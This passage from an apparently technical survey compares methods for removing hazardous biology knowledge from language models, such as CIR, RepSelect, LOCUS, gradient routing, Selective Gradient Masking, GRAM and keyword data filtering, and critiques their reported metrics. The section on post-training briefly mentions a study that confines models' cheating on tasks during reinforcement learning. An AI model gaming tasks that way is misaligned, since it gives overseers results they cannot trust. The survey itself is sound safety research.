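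A later method, from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), looks closer to the target. It restricts its edits with a null-space projection, which broadly means allowing only weight changes that don't affect the activations typical of text the model should keep. The paper reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. Its MMLU evaluation concentrates on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which makes it more demanding than MMLU as a whole. But the MMLU figure is still an average, which can hide a large loss in one topic. In the table above, the average of Zephyr-7B's virology and college biology scores would have fallen by 15 points, even though nearly all of the loss was in virology.

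### Removing what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning fails because it changes representations that are too general. Their starting point is the way a single fact changes a weight matrix. For one token, the update is the product *ga*ᵀ, where *a* is the activations entering the matrix and *g* is the gradient arriving at its output. The similarity between the updates for two facts is then:

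cos(update₁, update₂) = cos(*a*₁, *a*₂) × cos(*g*₁, *g*₂)

If two facts produce similar activations and similar gradients, any attempt to forget one of them will also damage the other.

Sondej and Yang compared forgetting updates in a version of Llama with about a billion weights. The update for forgetting "The capital of France is Paris" had a similarity of 84% to the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain. An update can make "Paris" less likely by damaging the model's knowledge of what a capital is, or of what kind of word should follow "is", and either would make "Madrid" less likely too. More distant facts were much safer, with a similarity of 10% for the fact that salt contains sodium and 4% for the fact that Mozart was Austrian.

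The 84% figure compares updates, so it predicts damage but does not measure it. The German sentence for the same fact about Paris had a similarity of only 54%. By this measure, using gradient ascent to forget a fact would do more harm to a different fact in similar words than to the same fact in another language.

One remedy is to leave individual weights out of the unlearning update if a control fact also needs them. Sondej and Yang tested this by making a model forget the capital of France, with the capital of Italy as the control, and measuring the effect on the capital of Spain. Damage to the Spain fact was still 33% as large as the forgetting that carried over to a reworded version of the France fact. Leaving out whole rows and columns of the weight matrix lowered this to 5%. Rows correspond to entries in the gradient and columns to entries in the activations, which suggested cleaning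 those two vectors before multiplying them to compute the update.

Their method, **Collapse of Irrelevant Representations** (CIR), does this for the activations in two steps:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*m*)*m*

*a*″ = *a*′ − Σ(*a*′·*pᵢ*)*pᵢ*

Here *m* is the average activation, scaled to length 1, and the *pᵢ* are the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most across the training text. CIR removes common directions from the gradients in the same way and builds the update from what is left. It recomputes these directions after each pass through the forget set because they drift as the model changes.

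A small example shows why removing a shared direction can work. Suppose two facts produce the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first number stands for something they share, such as being about capitals. Their cosine similarity is 0.99. Removing the shared direction leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of zero, so an update built from the first no longer affects the second.

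CIR assumes that whatever is common is irrelevant to the target. For biology, Sondej and Yang find the common directions in the forget set itself, so the method should spare anything shared by all the hazardous facts, such as the general idea of a virus, without anyone having to list the neighbours. They warn that the assumption suits knowledge better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations may be common across all kinds of text.

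The method also needs a loss to produce the gradients. Sondej and Yang adapted one from Circuit Breakers, an earlier method for making a model's activations on harmful text as unlike the original ones as possible. Their version penalises the dot product between the new and original outputs of each layer's MLP until it reaches zero. Models are thought to store most of their facts in the MLPs, and Sondej and Yang report that targeting them improved the trade-off between forgetting and damage by 40%.

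### What the thirty-fold gains measure

On Llama 3.1 8B, CIR unlearned hazardous facts more than 30 times as effectively as Circuit Breakers, the better of the two baselines, while doing 30 times less damage. The other baseline was Gradient Difference. Both figures need some explanation.

The first ratio compares CIR with the best baseline by how far WMDP accuracy remained below its starting level after retraining on related facts. It was 80 on biology and 30 on cybersecurity. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so a ratio of 80 implies that the best baseline's accuracy remained less than about one point below its starting level. The ratio is therefore large as much because the baselines failed as because CIR succeeded.

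The second figure, the factor of 30, follows from stopping rules that Sondej and Yang set in advance. They stopped CIR when its loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%, but let the baselines continue to 3%. They had a good reason for the looser limit, since no baseline lowered accuracy by more than a point within the stricter one.

WikiText is also a distant neighbour. If one token in a thousand came from virology articles, the loss on those tokens could double without raising the average loss by more than 0.1%. Sondej and Yang used general biology web pages as the retain set, and they measured damage on their retain sets in a preliminary experiment. But those pages cover biology in general, and the main comparison doesn't include medicine or virology.

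The target was also narrow. The experimenters selected 144 biology questions that the model could answer better than chance and turned each into three short sentences. These sentences formed the forget set, which included the facts used in the evaluation. CIR removed a list of known facts, whereas Li and colleagues had tried to remove a whole field using papers about it. Sondej and Yang say that real biological safety would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that the text for this doesn't yet exist.

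### RepSelect

In June 2026, the same researchers and a colleague published a successor. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, keep the idea of removing common directions but simplify the rest. CIR analyses activations and gradients separately, and RepSelect gets both from the gradient of the weight matrix. It adds up this gradient over the whole forget set and splits it into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition, a standard technique that also gives each piece a strength λ. RepSelect then weakens the strongest directions, where CIR deletes them:

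*a*′ = *a* − Σ(1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(*a*·*vᵢ*)*vᵢ*

The sum covers the strongest directions *vᵢ*, and λ_min is the smallest strength among them. The formula multiplies the part of *a* along each direction by λ_min/λᵢ. If the strengths range from 100 down to 1, the part along the strongest direction shrinks to 1% of its size and the part along the weakest is unchanged. RepSelect scales the gradients the same way, so the directions that would have dominated the update contribute least. After both reductions, a piece that began with strength 100 ends at 0.01, while the piece of strength 1 stays at 1.

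RepSelect then updates the weights with a single step of gradient ascent along the filtered gradient. Before computing the gradient, it also trains a temporary LoRA on the forget set to bring out behaviour that the model normally hides. The LoRA made little difference for WMDP but helped with tendencies such as sycophancy.

Sondej and colleagues offer better evidence than the Paris example that the strongest directions are shared. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest directions in the activations on hazardous biology also accounted for 36% of the variation in activations on general biology text. When projected onto the model's vocabulary, the strong directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", while the weak ones responded to specialised content. Four baseline methods, including RMU, put 33% to 41% of the weight change that the team analysed into those 50 directions,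 compared with about 6% for RepSelect. If ordinary virology depends on the general idea of a virus, an edit like RepSelect's ought to spare it.

The comparison is also fairer than the one for CIR. It covers three models and five datasets, and every method had the same limit on how far its WikiText predictions could drift. Within that limit, RMU hardly reduced the probability of correct WMDP-Bio answers on Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient ascent without the filter also failed, which is good evidence that the filter caused the improvement. After retraining, the method with the filter had a drop in the probability of the correct or harmful answer that was 4 to 40 times as large as the best of five baselines, with a median of 10.

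MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original, but losing virology completely would lower the MMLU score by no more than one point. Neither this result nor the WikiText limit can therefore distinguish an edit that spared virology from one that destroyed it. The analysis of directions gives some reason to expect that virology was spared, but it describes the model's activations, not its answers to virology questions.

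Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that finds the common directions in the retain set and weakens them more strongly. They argue mathematically that, for a fixed amount of change on the retain set, the most effective update divides each direction by its variance on that set. The variant did better on three of the five datasets and about equally well on WMDP. However, it again depends partly on a list of what to keep, because a neighbour missing from the retain set no longer influences which directions the filter weakens.

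### LOCUS

CIR and RepSelect treat frequency as a sign of irrelevance. LOCUS, which Das and Roy describe in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), instead looks for the difference between hazardous and harmless uses of the same subject. An AI model rewrites each hazardous WMDP question as a benign one, keeping the topic, structure and approximate length. Comparing the two should cancel out what they share and leave what is specific to the hazard.

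LOCUS begins by finding the parts of the model that matter. It runs both prompts, copies one part's activations from the benign run into the hazardous run, and records how far this lowers the model's preference for the right answer. It then copies in the other direction and records how far the preference rises. The score for each part is:

*C* = (drop when benign activations replace hazardous ones) + β × (rise when hazardous activations replace benign ones)

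The search starts with whole layers and narrows to single weight matrices. The top 20% of the parts accounted for about 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, 51% in Gemma 3 4B and 47% in Phi-4-mini. Editing these parts lowered WMDP accuracy more than editing the same number chosen at random, at least when the number was small. Location therefore matters, but these results don't show a single part responsible for hazardous biology.

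Within the selected matrices, LOCUS subtracts the activations on each benign prompt from those on its hazardous partner. The main directions of these differences form the **capability subspace**, *V*. A separate set of benign text gives the **utility subspace**, *U*, the main directions that general abilities use. Das and Roy measure the overlap between them as:

Ω = ‖*U*ᵀ*V*‖² / *r*

where *r* is the number of directions in *V*. This is the average share of each capability direction's squared length that lies inside the utility subspace. It is 0 when the two are perpendicular and 1 when utility contains the whole capability.

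The measured overlap was between 0.19 and 0.32, which Das and Roy describe as partial separation. The utility subspace has at most 64 dimensions, and the activations that LOCUS analyses in Qwen3-8B have 4,096, so a random direction would have an expected overlap of at most 64/4,096, or about 0.016. The hazardous directions are thus mostly distinct from general abilities but overlap with them much more than random directions would.

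LOCUS removes the overlapping part of *V* and edits each selected matrix using the remaining directions, *Q*:

*W*′ = *W*(*I* − λ*QQ*ᵀ)

At full strength (λ = 1), the matrix maps any input along *Q* to zero. This is equivalent to subtracting one rank-one piece for each direction. These pieces are similar to those in parameter decomposition, but their read directions come from comparing prompts.

A short round of further training then suppresses what remains. It first removes from the forgetting gradient any component that lies along the gradients for benign text, then changes only a small share of the weights in the selected matrices. In the notation used for gradient ascent, removing that component sets ∇*A*·∇*F* to zero for whatever the benign text covers. The protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps, and restricting the update to certain weights brings back a little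 of the overlap.

### Which neighbours LOCUS spared

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on the three parts of WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's utility. Gradient ascent on all the weights reached a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of utility. The gap may be wider, because the benchmark scores that Das and Roy list for gradient ascent give about 79% by their formula. The results for the other two models were similar. A method that alters representations without first locating them came much closer to LOCUS, keeping 94.0% of utility at 42.9% accuracy.

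The utility score averages five broad tests, none specific to biology: MMLU, grade-school science questions, common-sense sentence completion, truthfulness, and the prediction of Wikipedia text. MMLU accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.9%, a drop large enough to hide the collapse of accuracy on virology and a few other subjects.

Das and Roy ran one test on nearer subjects. After they removed only biology from Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on hazardous chemistry went from 59.9% to 59.3%, and on cybersecurity from 61.7% to 61.2%. This shows that LOCUS doesn't simply suppress answers to technical questions of every kind. But keeping chemistry is weak evidence that a model has kept virology. When Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous chemistry fell by less than 4 points, while accuracy on virology fell by almost 30.

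The benign prompts are much more relevant to whether the model keeps closely related skills, since each one covers the same topic as a hazardous question without the harmful purpose. But Das and Roy used them only to build the edit, so their results don't show whether the edited model can still answer them.

The forgetting is also incomplete. Average accuracy of 38.9% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, and the model kept more than a third of its original advantage over chance. CUT took Zephyr-7B much closer to chance on biology, at 29.3%, and its performance in virology collapsed. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but LOCUS has not been put through the same test at that level of forgetting. Further forgetting appears to reduce utility. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, Das and Roy increased the editable share of the weights from 1% to 5%. Average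 WMDP accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, to 38.8%, and the share of utility that the model kept fell from 96.1% to 91.8%.

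## Confining a skill to removable weights during training

LOCUS had to search a finished model for directions specific to hazardous biology, and the directions it found partly overlapped with the ones the model used for general text. A developer who controls the training run can avoid this search by choosing in advance which weights will learn the skill. Deleting those weights after training removes whatever the model learned only in them.

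The argument for confining a skill during training is that ordinary training doesn't separate virology from medicine, because a model can reach the same loss either way. Any boundary between the two is accidental, and anyone who edits the model later has to work with it. Bushnaq was lucky to find a piece that mattered mostly for German. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues note in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that researchers have had only modest success in finding the exact part of a trained network that performs a given task. They suggest this may be why networks often relearn a skill quickly after someone removes it.

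Training can also prepare the rest of the model for the deletion. Weights that have always been active together come to depend on one another, so removing some of them from a finished model may damage skills unrelated to the target. If the training program regularly switches off the weights reserved for virology, the remaining weights learn to process general text without them.

Leaving virology documents out of the training data would also keep the skill out of the model, but only if the developer found them all. Supporters of confinement think it still works when some of these documents are unlabelled, and much of the evidence below concerns this claim.

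### Gradient routing

A training program computes gradients by starting from the loss and working backwards through the model's calculation. Gradient routing multiplies each backward step by a number that the developer chooses according to the text:

routed gradient at *v* = Σ α(*v*, *u*) × (routed gradient at *u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v*

Here *v* is any intermediate value the model computes, and the sum covers the values *u* that it computes directly from *v*. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 for virology text blocks the gradient at that point, so the weights behind it learn nothing from the text by that route. The α values affect how the weights are updated, but not how the model computes its predictions. To remove a skill, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers, route the gradients from text about the skill to them throughout training, and then delete those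 neurons.

One of their experiments shows both the appeal of the method and a risk. They trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to one number in its activations. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed the gradients for those words.

This spread is called **absorption**, and Cloud and colleagues explain it in terms of prediction error. Routing a few examples to chosen weights builds features there that are also useful for related text. Those features then help the model predict unlabelled text on the same subject, leaving less error for the other weights to correct. The skill therefore keeps collecting in the chosen weights even without labels. But a developer who wanted to delete California and keep Oregon might lose some of both.

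In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues targeted virology in a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The tokens included "vaccine", "tumor" and "cell", which are also common in harmless medical text. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on WMDP's biology papers and by 1.94 nats on general web text. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After a further brief retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on biology and 0.03 nats above it on web text. The test compared biology only with general text, so it did not measure the effect on medicine.

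In a footnote, Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a skill may necessarily harm the skills entangled with it, even with routing, and claim only that routing could plausibly give a better trade-off.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues, a team that includes two of the researchers behind gradient routing, published a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. Each layer of their models has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and an MLP, a bank of neurons that processes each token separately. Before training starts, the developer reserves a few heads and neurons in every layer as removable weights. The rest are permanent. The effect of each text then depends on its label:

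| Label on the text | Weights used for the prediction | Removable weights | Permanent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target skill | All | Change | Stay fixed |
| None | All | Change | Change |
| Safe to keep | Permanent only | Stay fixed | Change |

For a text with the target label, the program computes gradients for all the weights but sets those of the permanent weights to zero before the update. For a text labelled as safe, it sets the removable weights to zero before the model makes its prediction, so the prediction uses only the permanent weights. Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual, and here the method relies on absorption. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero.

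The masking on safe text addresses the problem in the 700-million-weight test, where deletion harmed the model's predictions on web text more than on biology. That model always had its extra neurons available during training, so it was never trained to predict web text without them.

The other change is where the program blocks the gradient. Cloud and colleagues blocked it at the activations, which also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets target text change some of the permanent weights. Selective Gradient Masking computes the full gradient and blocks only the update. The difference was large in a comparison on Wikipedia. The model trained with the older version finished with roughly the losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

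### Removing Spanish from a story model

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights. They trained it on short children's stories in English and on Spanish translations of the same stories, about 1.2 billion tokens in all. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer, or about 3% of each. To imitate an imperfect classifier, they removed the labels from some Spanish stories and mixed those stories with unlabelled English ones.

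When they hid even a small share of the Spanish in this way, a model trained on filtered data learned a good deal of the language, while the masked model learned much less. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's loss on Spanish after deletion was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. But it was worse at English than the filtered model, performing about as well as that model had after 80% of its training.

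To measure how much Spanish got into the permanent weights, the team defined a quantity called **leakage**:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) ÷ (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

To find the numerator of the leakage ratio, they trained ordinary models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how the Spanish loss fell. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the masked model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

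Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million weights. This trend is encouraging for using the method at scale, but all the models tested were tiny by current standards. The figures may also understate leakage somewhat, because Shilov and colleagues did not apply their usual correction for extremely low word probabilities in this measurement. Without it, a model that suppressed Spanish words without forgetting them would seem to have leaked less than it had.

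The team also looked for absorption directly. They took a model trained with perfect labels, turned off all the masking, and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish text changed the removable weights far more than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs, but both languages changed the permanent weights by similar amounts. Because little Spanish had leaked into the permanent weights, Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, but they leave this question open.

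Spanish was fairly easy to confine in this design because English was the only other language. The German experiment included French, Spanish and Italian, and its most informative results came from those languages. The story test doesn't show whether the masked model would have kept Italian or Portuguese.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second test, by Shilov and colleagues, has real neighbours. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. The target was biology and the neighbours were medicine, chemistry and earth science, all of which Wybitul and colleagues later used too. An automatic classifier gave each article one label, so articles with other labels still contained plenty of biology. The removable weights were 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.

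The team compared masking with two kinds of filtering. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed all three neighbouring subjects, which the team considered the most likely to contain stray biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, with extra general articles replacing those removed.

A difference in loss is hard to interpret because each reduction takes more computing power than the last. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted a curve relating loss to computing power for ordinary models and used it to express damage as a **compute penalty**. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computing power.

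| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on the three neighbours | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The numbers are negative because the filtered models trained on extra general articles. Shilov and colleagues report the penalty of masking on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others, but the discrepancy makes no practical difference.

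The damage to the neighbours matters much more, and here the result is less favourable than the paper's main claim of a better trade-off. By this measure, masking did over five times as much damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science as the weak filter, but it also removed more biology. An ordinary model needs about 5% of the full computing power to match the weakly filtered model's biology, but only 1% to match the masked model's.

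The paper bases its claim on the trade-off curves, which follow each model through its training. At any given loss on the neighbours, the masked model had a higher loss on biology. This is a fair comparison of the curves, but it compares the finished masked model with a weakly filtered model whose training stopped early. A developer who cared mainly about medicine would finish training the filtered model and accept its slightly lower loss on biology.

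Absorption probably accounts for some of the damage. Most of the medical articles were unlabelled, so they could change the removable weights during training, and deleting those weights discarded whatever they had learned from the articles. Versions of the method that let biology text change some of the permanent weights scored better on the neighbours, but removed less biology and had worse trade-off curves overall.

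Two other results suggest that the forgetting was real. The loss rose across a wide range of words in biology articles, so a few extreme values do not explain the average. The masked model also took about as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered one. Shilov and colleagues repeated the main experiment with military history as the target and saw the same pattern.

The experiment was less successful at producing two useful models from one run. The standard version was already poor at biology before deletion, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights had been free to learn it. A looser version had a penalty of only 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version comes much closer to providing a skill that a developer could switch on for a trusted laboratory, but deletion removes the skill less thoroughly.

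### A separate module for each subject

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, take up the idea of a switch. Roland and colleagues developed the method at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. They keep a large core MLP in every layer and add a small extra MLP, or module, for each subject they may want to remove. With four subjects, the output of the combined layer is:

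output = core(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*x*)

Each *E* is a module, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A developer can also set *m* between 0 and 1 to restore the subject gradually.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Every virology batch updates the module, but only some batches, half in the main experiment, also update the core and the other shared weights. When the model trains on general text, every batch updates the core, and the program sometimes switches on a random module too. This keeps the model's general abilities stable whichever modules are on.

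Letting the shared weights learn some virology is a deliberate compromise. It makes the full model better at virology, but the knowledge in those weights remains after the module is removed. Roland and colleagues tested the whole range of such compromises on children's stories and found that all the scores rose together, including the score on the topics they wanted to remove.

Their measure is the **compute ratio**, which is closely related to the compute penalty:

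compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) ÷ (steps in its full training run)

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and reaches a certain virology loss at step 60,000. Another model that finishes training with the same loss has a compute ratio of 0.60 on virology, or a 40% penalty. The aim is a ratio near 1 on the skills the model should keep and a low ratio on the skill it should lose.

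Loss falls slowly as training continues, so a large change in the ratio can correspond to a small change in loss, and a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model has lost 40% of the skill. If loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.1, for example, that ratio would mean a loss only 5% higher.

### From children's stories to 5 billion weights

The first test used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, their own modules. They compared the result with five models, one trained without any of the four topics and four trained with one of those topics each.

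| Average compute ratio | One model with modules | Five filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Topics removed | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Most of what it takes to predict a story about aliens is ordinary storytelling, which the other topics also teach, so a ratio of 0.78 on a topic absent from the training data does not necessarily mean poor forgetting. Sample outputs show the difference more clearly. Given an opening in which a boy hears a whirring noise before dawn, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

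For a more realistic test, the team trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general data included papers in the same format as the virology papers, so that a low score on virology would reflect their content rather than their format.

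The single model again scored about the same as the five filtered models on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it lost. Training all five filtered models took five times as much computing power. Roland and colleagues got equally good results here by training a model on the general data alone and then adding each subject in a separate LoRA, which a developer could also delete. This result supports separating subjects early in training, since the base model never trained on the sensitive text, but it gives no reason to prefer gradient routing over the simpler LoRA method.

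The modules combined better than the LoRAs did. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas the LoRAs interfered with one another and every score fell. Four modules, each on or off, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. But Roland and colleagues report results only for no modules, each module alone and all four together, so the ten pairs and triples are untested.

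The team got similar results at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, when they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. Larger models trained on more data fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but stayed close to them on general text and virology. Roland and colleagues think this is because small models learn mostly general features of language, which help with any subject, while larger ones learn more that is specific to each subject. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and a change in how they combined gradients made the 5-billion-weight model keep virology better than the trend suggested.

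This trend is easy to misread because the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried about what an attacker could do with a model would care about that absolute ability.

The modules showed their clearest advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and the LoRA method had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. With GRAM, unlabelled text trained the core and all four modules. After deletion, GRAM's average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering.

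The gap between 0.60 and 0.85 is large and fits the results that Shilov and colleagues had with Spanish. Three details limit how far it applies:

- Roland and colleagues had to shrink the modules from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25% to get good results.
- They report scores only with all four modules off, so it is unclear whether the unlabelled virology ended up in the virology module or was spread over all four. If it was spread out, removing virology alone would work less well.
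- They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the documents that look least like virology. They list this as an open question.

### Whether nearby biology survives

None of these experiments separately measures the effect on the harmless biology closest to virology. When Roland and colleagues removed virology, the only other subjects they scored separately were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which have little in common with it. Any immunology or general medicine in the web text counted only towards the average for general data, where a large loss of ability in either subject could easily go unnoticed.

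The virology module also learned from virology papers of every kind, so deleting it is meant to remove knowledge of vaccine research along with anything dangerous. In a few example sentences, deleting it raised the loss mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly at all on ordinary words. The deletion removed a specialist vocabulary precisely, but immunologists need much of it too.

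The closest evidence for a model trained from scratch is therefore the 38% penalty in the Wikipedia test. That figure is an average over three subjects, and the penalty may have been larger for medicine, which is nearer to biology than earth science is.

Better evidence on neighbours comes from models that had already finished pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that the router chose more often for biology text than for general text. During further training, biology text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones, while the router learned to send biology to the new experts. They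 then deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU to remove the remaining biology knowledge.

On Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 32.4% on WMDP biology and from 82.4% to 77.2% on MMLU. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, ten biology and health subjects close to the target made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop. These proportions imply that accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more in those ten subjects and by only 1 to 3 points in the others.

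The new experts also didn't protect neighbouring subjects better than ordinary unlearning did. On Google's Gemma 4, RMU alone produced similar forgetting and left accuracy in the ten subjects at 60.4%, compared with 59.8% for the new method. On a third model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered WMDP biology accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU clean-up caused most of the further fall to 29.6%.

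Supporters of early separation could reasonably reply that these models already had biology knowledge spread across weights that the new training didn't update, such as those in the attention heads. Intern-S2 fits that explanation well, but it doesn't show that a model built with removable experts from the start would have kept more of its medical knowledge.

Another way to protect neighbours is to confine only what is unique to a document and leave shared knowledge alone. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) did this in a model with 1 billion weights trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. The model used 500 shared neurons for every article, plus 100 chosen at random for each article from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's 100 neurons removed most facts found only in that article and preserved those that also appeared elsewhere,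 much as retraining without the article would. This method can target a single article, but a hazardous fact that appears in two articles would survive the removal of either. A source can also be larger than one article, since Ghosal and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books as a group, but the developer has to define it before training.

### Size, post-training and production use

The models in the two main studies were small. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, and their largest model was too weak to give meaningful scores on WMDP. Biology made up nearly 4% of its training text, probably far more than hazardous material would in practice. Roland and colleagues went up to 5 billion weights, but they also measured loss rather than task performance. Loss usually predicts performance fairly well, but a higher loss on virology papers doesn't show which laboratory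 problems a model can no longer help solve.

Neither team tested the effect of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say it could strengthen or erode the separation. Only Jin and colleagues provide evidence of its effect on a removed subject. They put the new experts back, trained the whole model to follow instructions on data without life-science material, and deleted the experts again. With the experts deleted, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 32.4% before this training to 42.8% after it on Qwen3.5, and from 29.6% to 55.0% on Intern-S2, so the separation held much better in Qwen3.5. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used routing during post-training on models of up to 32 billion weights, but they confined a behaviour (cheating on tasks) rather than a subject.

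As of July 2026, Anthropic had not applied GRAM to any production model. Roland and colleagues expect this would take significant engineering work and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

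## Leaving the skill out of the training data

Data filtering keeps virology text out of training, so the developer has nothing to delete afterwards. Before training, a classifier scores the data, and the developer discards whatever scores too high and trains the model as usual on the rest. Gradient routing instead trains the model on the virology text and controls which weights learn from it.

Filtering can separate a skill from its neighbours only as precisely as the labels do. A perfect classifier for hazardous biology would leave every article on vaccines and immunology in the training data. Real classifiers confuse neighbouring subjects, and developers who fear missing something tend to remove too much. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the strict filter also removed the neighbouring subjects to catch stray biology, and it damaged the model's knowledge of those subjects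 far more than the weak filter did.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes. **Precision** is the share of removed documents that were about the target. **Recall** is the share of target documents that the filter removed.

precision = (target documents removed) ÷ (all documents removed)

recall = (target documents removed) ÷ (all target documents)

Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 100 about virology, and a filter removes 200 documents, 90 of them about virology. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%, and its precision is 90/200, or 45%. The model will still learn some virology from the 10 documents that the filter missed. It will also lose whatever it would have learned from the 110 removed documents that were not about virology. Most of these will share a vocabulary with virology, as papers on immunology and medicine do, so low precision lowers performance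 on the adjacent set first.

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for removal. Lowering it raises recall and usually lowers precision, which gives filtering its own trade-off curve. Researchers often combine the two numbers into one, the **F1 score**:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the filter above, F1 is 0.60. A perfect filter would score 1.

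Precision also depends on how common the target is. The filter above wrongly removed 110 of 9,900 harmless documents, or about 1.1%. If only 10 of the 10,000 documents had been about virology, a filter with the same error rates would have removed 9 of them and 111 harmless ones, and its precision would have been 7.5%. A filter will therefore be more precise on a test set rich in the target than on ordinary web text, where hazardous biology is rare.

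### A keyword filter for hazardous biology

The best-documented test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the filtering. The filtering targeted the kind of biology knowledge that WMDP tests.

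Their filter has two stages. The first removes any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers in the WMDP forget set. The second, which the team used only in some versions, is a small classifier that checks the removed documents and can restore them.

On a set of labelled documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. That precision is only about 8 points higher than a filter would get by removing every document, because about 36% of the documents were on target. But the harmless documents in this set were unusually hard to classify, since many were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged.

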